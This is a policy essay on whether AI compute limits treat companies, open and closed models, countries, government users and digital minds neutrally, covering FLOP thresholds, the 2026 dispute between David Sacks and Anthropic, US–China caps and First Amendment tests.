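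The American export rule of November 2026 treats number formats differently, by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits. An H100 gets about the same score in 16-bit format (989 × 16) as in 8-bit format (1,979 × 8), so the choice of format barely affects how the rule rates the chip. But a customer just under the limit, with 760 H100s, can do twice as many operations per second by training in 8 bits instead of 16.

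Differences in architecture are harder to handle, because a compute threshold can separate equally capable models even when their compute is counted correctly. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model needs a third as much training compute as a conventional model to reach the same ability. If the conventional model took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the mixture-of-experts model took 8 × 10^24, and only the conventional model is above a threshold of 10^25.

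If one training method is three times as efficient as another, two equally capable models fall on opposite sides of a 10^25 FLOP threshold only when the less efficient one took between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Above that range, both exceed the threshold. Raising the threshold would move the problem to larger models. A regulator could adjust each total for the efficiency of the training method, but it would need a reliable estimate of that efficiency. It is easier to keep the unadjusted count and let the regulator designate capable models below the threshold, as the EU does. Transformer's 2024 defence of thresholds accepts a similar clause for models that perform like those above the threshold, though it calls this "a bit of a fudge".

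### Companies and fixed costs

The same rule costs small companies a larger share of their revenue, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose that tests, lawyers and an outside evaluator cost $2 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company with $20 million in sales, 0.4% for one with $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $20 billion. A sensible test is to compare this share for the smallest and largest companies the rule covers.

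David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, has made the best-known objection of this kind. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture means getting regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

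A year later, while Anthropic's draft bill was circulating in Congress, Sacks questioned the threshold itself, asking on X on 17 October 2026, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" The post is reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His post is the clearest public sign that the draft kept the 10²⁵ threshold from Anthropic's June framework.

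David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei (2026) set out principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute leading models now take, and that rich laboratories can afford compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers.

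Anthropic's main answer is that its framework would apply only to developers with a minimum AI revenue or research budget, as Quartz (2026) reported in June. A start-up that spends $14 million on a 10^25 run would have no duties. However, Baker Botts attributes this condition to the framework and doesn't confirm that the draft bill includes it. Anthony Cimino's public defence of the draft, which thezvi reprinted, answered criticism about state laws, the court's power to block models, the level of harm required and the lessons of the summer's incidents, but not about the compute threshold.

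If the bill keeps the financial condition, Sacks is wrong about start-ups but could be right about "eventually". If the cost of computation keeps falling by a factor of 1.35 a year, a 10^25 run will cost about $3 million in five years. Almost any software company could then afford one, so only the financial condition would limit which companies the law covers. Many established companies might pass $500 million in "AI revenue" just by adding AI to products they already sell. Congress could meet this objection by raising both thresholds over time.

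Transformer's argument that compute thresholds protect start-ups depends on the threshold rising slowly, so it doesn't apply to a threshold fixed at 10^25. A regulator could therefore accept both that argument and Sacks's complaint, and conclude that the threshold should go up.

Industry groups have opposed even laws with high thresholds. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that a network backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fought Illinois's SB 315, though the article says the bill applies only to the very largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. A large company might support a law because compliance is cheap, or because the law hurts smaller rivals more. The second motive makes less sense when the main duties don't apply to those rivals.

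Sacks also objects to compulsory testing itself. In August he wrote that it would create long queues for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's columnist replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison shows that competition can survive regulation, but restaurant inspections are cheap, so it is little help in estimating the cost of testing a frontier model.

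Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks's preferred alternative is product liability, and notes that strict European liability rules start on 9 December. Liability needs no compute threshold and makes a company pay only for harm. But it isn't neutral between companies either. A start-up with $10 million in assets can lose only $10 million, even if its model causes a billion dollars of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains it much less than it restrains a rich company.

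### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies. The rules would apply to a company because of a feature of its business, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and its duties would extend to everything it does with frontier AI.

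Supporters of a spending test argue that many of the risks come from a company's conduct as a whole. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before release, guard its weights badly, or combine several models into one system. A law triggered by each model's training compute is poorly suited to these activities. It also goes out of date when developers find another way to make models capable, as they did with reasoning models. A spending test gives the same result whatever architecture or number format a company's models use, and it automatically exempts small developers.

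A limit based on spending would miss a laboratory that spends $200 million a year and trains a very capable model to imitate a rival's. It would also miss one that splits its research among legally separate firms, unless the law adds their spending together. Yet it might cover a large company that spends $1 billion on AI for advertising and never builds anything dangerous. It therefore makes sense to cover developers that have both a large budget and at least one model above a compute threshold, and to let the regulator add unusual cases. This combined test no longer treats large and small developers of equally dangerous models alike, but legislators can defend the difference on the grounds that it spares small firms.

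A rule that applies to every large developer can still burden some more than others. Amodei urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train the next ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A 90-day wait would take up half the time between models for a company with a new model every six months, but only an eighth for a company with a new one every two years.

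### Open and closed weights

Training compute doesn't depend on whether a developer later publishes the weights, so a threshold for deciding who has duties applies equally to open and closed models. The duties themselves may still favor one over the other. One way to check is to ask who could still carry out each duty once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model after download |
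|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer | Developer |
| Reporting incidents | Developer, from its own records | Developer, if someone tells it |
| Fixing or withdrawing the model | Developer | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Limiting each customer's use | Developer or cloud company | Cloud company; nobody on private machines |
| Keeping the weights secret | Developer | Impossible |

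The EU exempts providers of openly licensed models from writing certain technical documents, but the exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. A provider that openly releases a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore has continuing duties that it can only partly perform.

The hardest case is when someone downloads a model and removes its safeguards. This may take very little computation, far less than a third of the original training compute, the level at which a modifier usually becomes responsible under the Commission's guidelines. The modifier then has none of a provider's duties, and the original developer, who still has them, doesn't control the dangerous version. A law could instead require developers to include versions without safeguards in their tests before publication.

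A cap on the compute each operator uses to run models can favour open weights. Under a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s per operator, or about 10,000 H100s, a closed company that served a million instances of a 100-billion-parameter model from 100,000 H100s would be in violation. If 20 companies each ran an open model of the same size on 5,000 H100s, they would serve as many instances in total without any of them violating the cap. Lawmakers who care about the total number of instances would have to cap the total compute across all operators and then decide how to divide it among them.

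### Countries and existing leads

An equal limit can help whoever is ahead. A cap on new training runs leaves existing models in use, so the country with the largest finished model keeps it. The effects of limiting total capacity are less obvious because they depend on the ratio between the two countries' capacities.

By IFP's estimate, the leading American companies' 16-fold advantage in compute is worth a lead of about 13 months, before the Chinese companies learn anything from American models. If each doubling of the ratio is worth the same amount of time, then:

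lead in months = 13 × log(ratio) ÷ log(16)

Give the American side 160 units of compute and the Chinese side 10:

| Limit | American units | Chinese units | Ratio | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or both freeze | 160 | 10 | 16 | 13 months |
| Both halve their compute | 80 | 5 | 16 | 13 months |
| Same ceiling of 40 units for both | 40 | 10 | 4 | 6.5 months |
| Americans alone halve theirs | 80 | 10 | 8 | 10 months |
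| Chinese side held to 10% | 160 | 16 | 10 | 11 months |

Equal percentage cuts preserve the whole lead, while an equal ceiling halves it. Negotiators could describe either as equal treatment, so each side would presumably insist on the one that favors it.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed an openly unequal limit. According to ChinaTalk, he wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in December 2025 to suggest a rolling cap on China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. He wanted to prevent "death by a thousand sub‐threshold chips", in which China accumulates a large amount of compute from chips too weak to fall under existing export controls. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would already exceed the cap unless the United States has at least 25 million.

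A cap of this kind rises and falls with American capacity. If the United States halved its compute, China would have to do the same, and the ratio would still be at least ten to one. American export controls can't limit the chips that Huawei makes in China. Washington could offset growing Chinese production only by allowing fewer imports, and once that production alone passed 10% of American capacity, there would be no imports left to cut.

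Equal totals wouldn't guarantee equal ability either. ChinaTalk compares two imaginary countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best, tightly linked in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million, most of them old or weak. Only the first could train and serve the next generation of frontier models, because the weak chips read their memory slowly and lose more time exchanging results. Nvidia's B200 reads 8 terabytes a second and Huawei's Ascend 910C reads 3.2. If producing a token for one user requires reading 100 gigabytes of weights, the B200 can produce 80 tokens a second and the Ascend 32. Moolenaar's proposal takes memory and network speed into account, which makes it more accurate but harder to calculate and easier to dispute.

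Official Chinese policy rejects unequal limits. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing published in 2023, says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes unilateral measures that obstruct others. It predates the calls for a slowdown in 2026, but a 10% cap would violate it. Some Chinese scientists support restraint that applies to everyone. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

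Sacks assumes that China wouldn't adopt American constraints. A different ChinaTalk article argues that Chinese companies would slow down somewhat anyway, because much of their progress comes from following American ones. They train on American models' answers, copy proven methods, and buy datasets cheaply a few months after American companies pay full price. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, their followers would also get it six months later. This would considerably weaken Sacks's objection, but there is little direct evidence of how much Chinese companies gain from following.

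Amodei would restrict both the US and China, but not equally. Along with domestic limits, he supports three bills that would tighten export restrictions on technology such as AI chips, according to The Business Times. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably describe that package as a blockade of China in exchange for a pause in the US.

### Government, military and safety work

Legislators often exempt the state from rules they write for companies. The EU AI Act, for instance, doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. With a threshold, such an exemption means that regulators get less information and fewer safeguards apply. With a cap, it can defeat the purpose of the limit, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a defence ministry owns it.

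A simple test of an exemption is to assume that the owner uses all the exempt compute for whatever the cap was meant to prevent. If a country has a million H100s and exempts a fifth of them for military use, the 200,000 exempt chips could perform 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, about six times a cap of 10^26 on a single run. In an international agreement, the other side would have to assume that the chips were being used this way, even if their owners were honest.

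A government could tell inspectors how many chips a military programme used without revealing what they computed. A cap on that number would limit how much secret training the country could do, but it could still decide what to train within the cap. The law should also apply the ordinary rules when a company puts a military model to commercial use. Otherwise a company could train above the cap under a defence contract and sell the result.

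Exempting safety research requires deciding which work qualifies, the same classification problem that auditors face. A fixed allowance, such as 10% of a company's compute, limits how much the company can gain by labelling other work as safety research. The allowance can still favour large developers, since 10% of 100,000 chips supports far more research than 10% of 1,000.

### Content neutrality and the First Amendment

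Neutrality has a narrower meaning in American constitutional law. Under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power over speech, courts first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning it applies because of a topic or message. They strike down most content-based laws, since the government must show that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts are more lenient with content-neutral laws, which burden speech for some other reason, as a limit on the volume of outdoor concerts does.

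The usual test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever people meant by burning them. Under the O'Brien test, a law that incidentally restricts speech is valid if it meets four conditions:

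- the government has the constitutional power to pass it
- it furthers an important or substantial interest
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression
- it restricts speech no more than the interest requires

A training threshold would probably pass this test. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, preventing biological attacks and cyberattacks is a substantial interest, and compute is counted the same way whether a developer trains on poems or on tax law. The threshold also doesn't forbid anything. The government would still need evidence that the danger is real, and compute is a weak measure of risk, which would help a challenger.

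The revoked executive order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A similar rule could be challenged because its duties would depend on what the data was about, though the government could answer that it was regulating a dangerous function and not an idea. Laws such as California's also require developers to publish their safety policies, and courts treat compelled speech separately. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle categories such as hate speech. An AI company could bring a similar challenge, and the state would reply that safety test results are facts about a product, unlike opinions about controversial speech.

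A cap on running models is harder to defend under O'Brien because it restricts far more expression. Millions of people use models to write, translate and look things up, and the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information as well as to speak. If a company had to ration answers to stay under its cap, a court would ask why the government hadn't restricted dangerous uses instead. The government wouldn't have to choose the least restrictive method, but it couldn't restrict much more speech than necessary. If a cap like Aguirre's counted only linked computation, it wouldn't restrict ordinary chats, so it would stand a better chance than a cap on a company's whole service.

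Minnesota once taxed paper and ink but exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publication used in a year, so only a few large newspapers paid. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press and, within the press, a handful of papers, even though it was neutral between opinions. A compute limit could be challenged on similar grounds, since it also restricts an input used to produce words and affects only a few large companies. The government's best reply is that it is targeting a specific danger from large models, whereas Minnesota only wanted revenue.

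All this assumes the First Amendment applies. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, but they have not settled whether a model's output counts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's answers were protected speech. If courts treated training as an industrial process with no expressive element, a cap on training might not need a First Amendment defence.

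### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, state and local governments may restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act applies whether or not the computation counts as speech. Its test is close to the one courts apply to content-based speech laws, so a content-neutral cap gets no easier review than a content-based one.

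The act gives examples of compelling interests, including fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. It also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls. A city limiting a data centre's noise could rely on the nuisance example. A state cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on running models would be much harder to justify, because the state would have to show that no milder measure would work. A duty to report large training runs might not fall under the act, since the developer could still carry them out.

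Montana's law mainly affects what the state and its cities can do by themselves. It can't block a federal cap, because valid federal law overrides state law. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later Montana legislature could repeal it or make an exception.

### Limits on copying digital minds

If some AI systems had interests of their own, the question of neutrality would extend to them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss what would follow if software could have experiences or preferences that mattered morally. Such minds could multiply much faster than people. If the number of copies of one mind doubled every day, there would be more than a billion after 30 days.

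If each copy had a vote, whoever could pay for the most copies would win elections. If each had a right to a minimum income, no state could afford it for long. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that societies couldn't simply extend the rights people have now, including free reproduction, to minds that copy so easily. They would have to restrict copying or change how votes and benefits work. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued elsewhere that the material a mind runs on should make no difference to its moral status. A limit on copying can be consistent with that principle if it is based on the speed of reproduction, because the same reason would apply to people who could double their numbers every day.

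The wording of such a limit could affect whether AI systems are preserved. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* recommends that developers keep enough stored information about advanced systems to reconstruct them later, in case they turn out to deserve it. Under a cap on running instances, an operator could still do this by storing a system instead of deleting it. A strict cap on the number of weight files could force the operator to destroy the stored copy.
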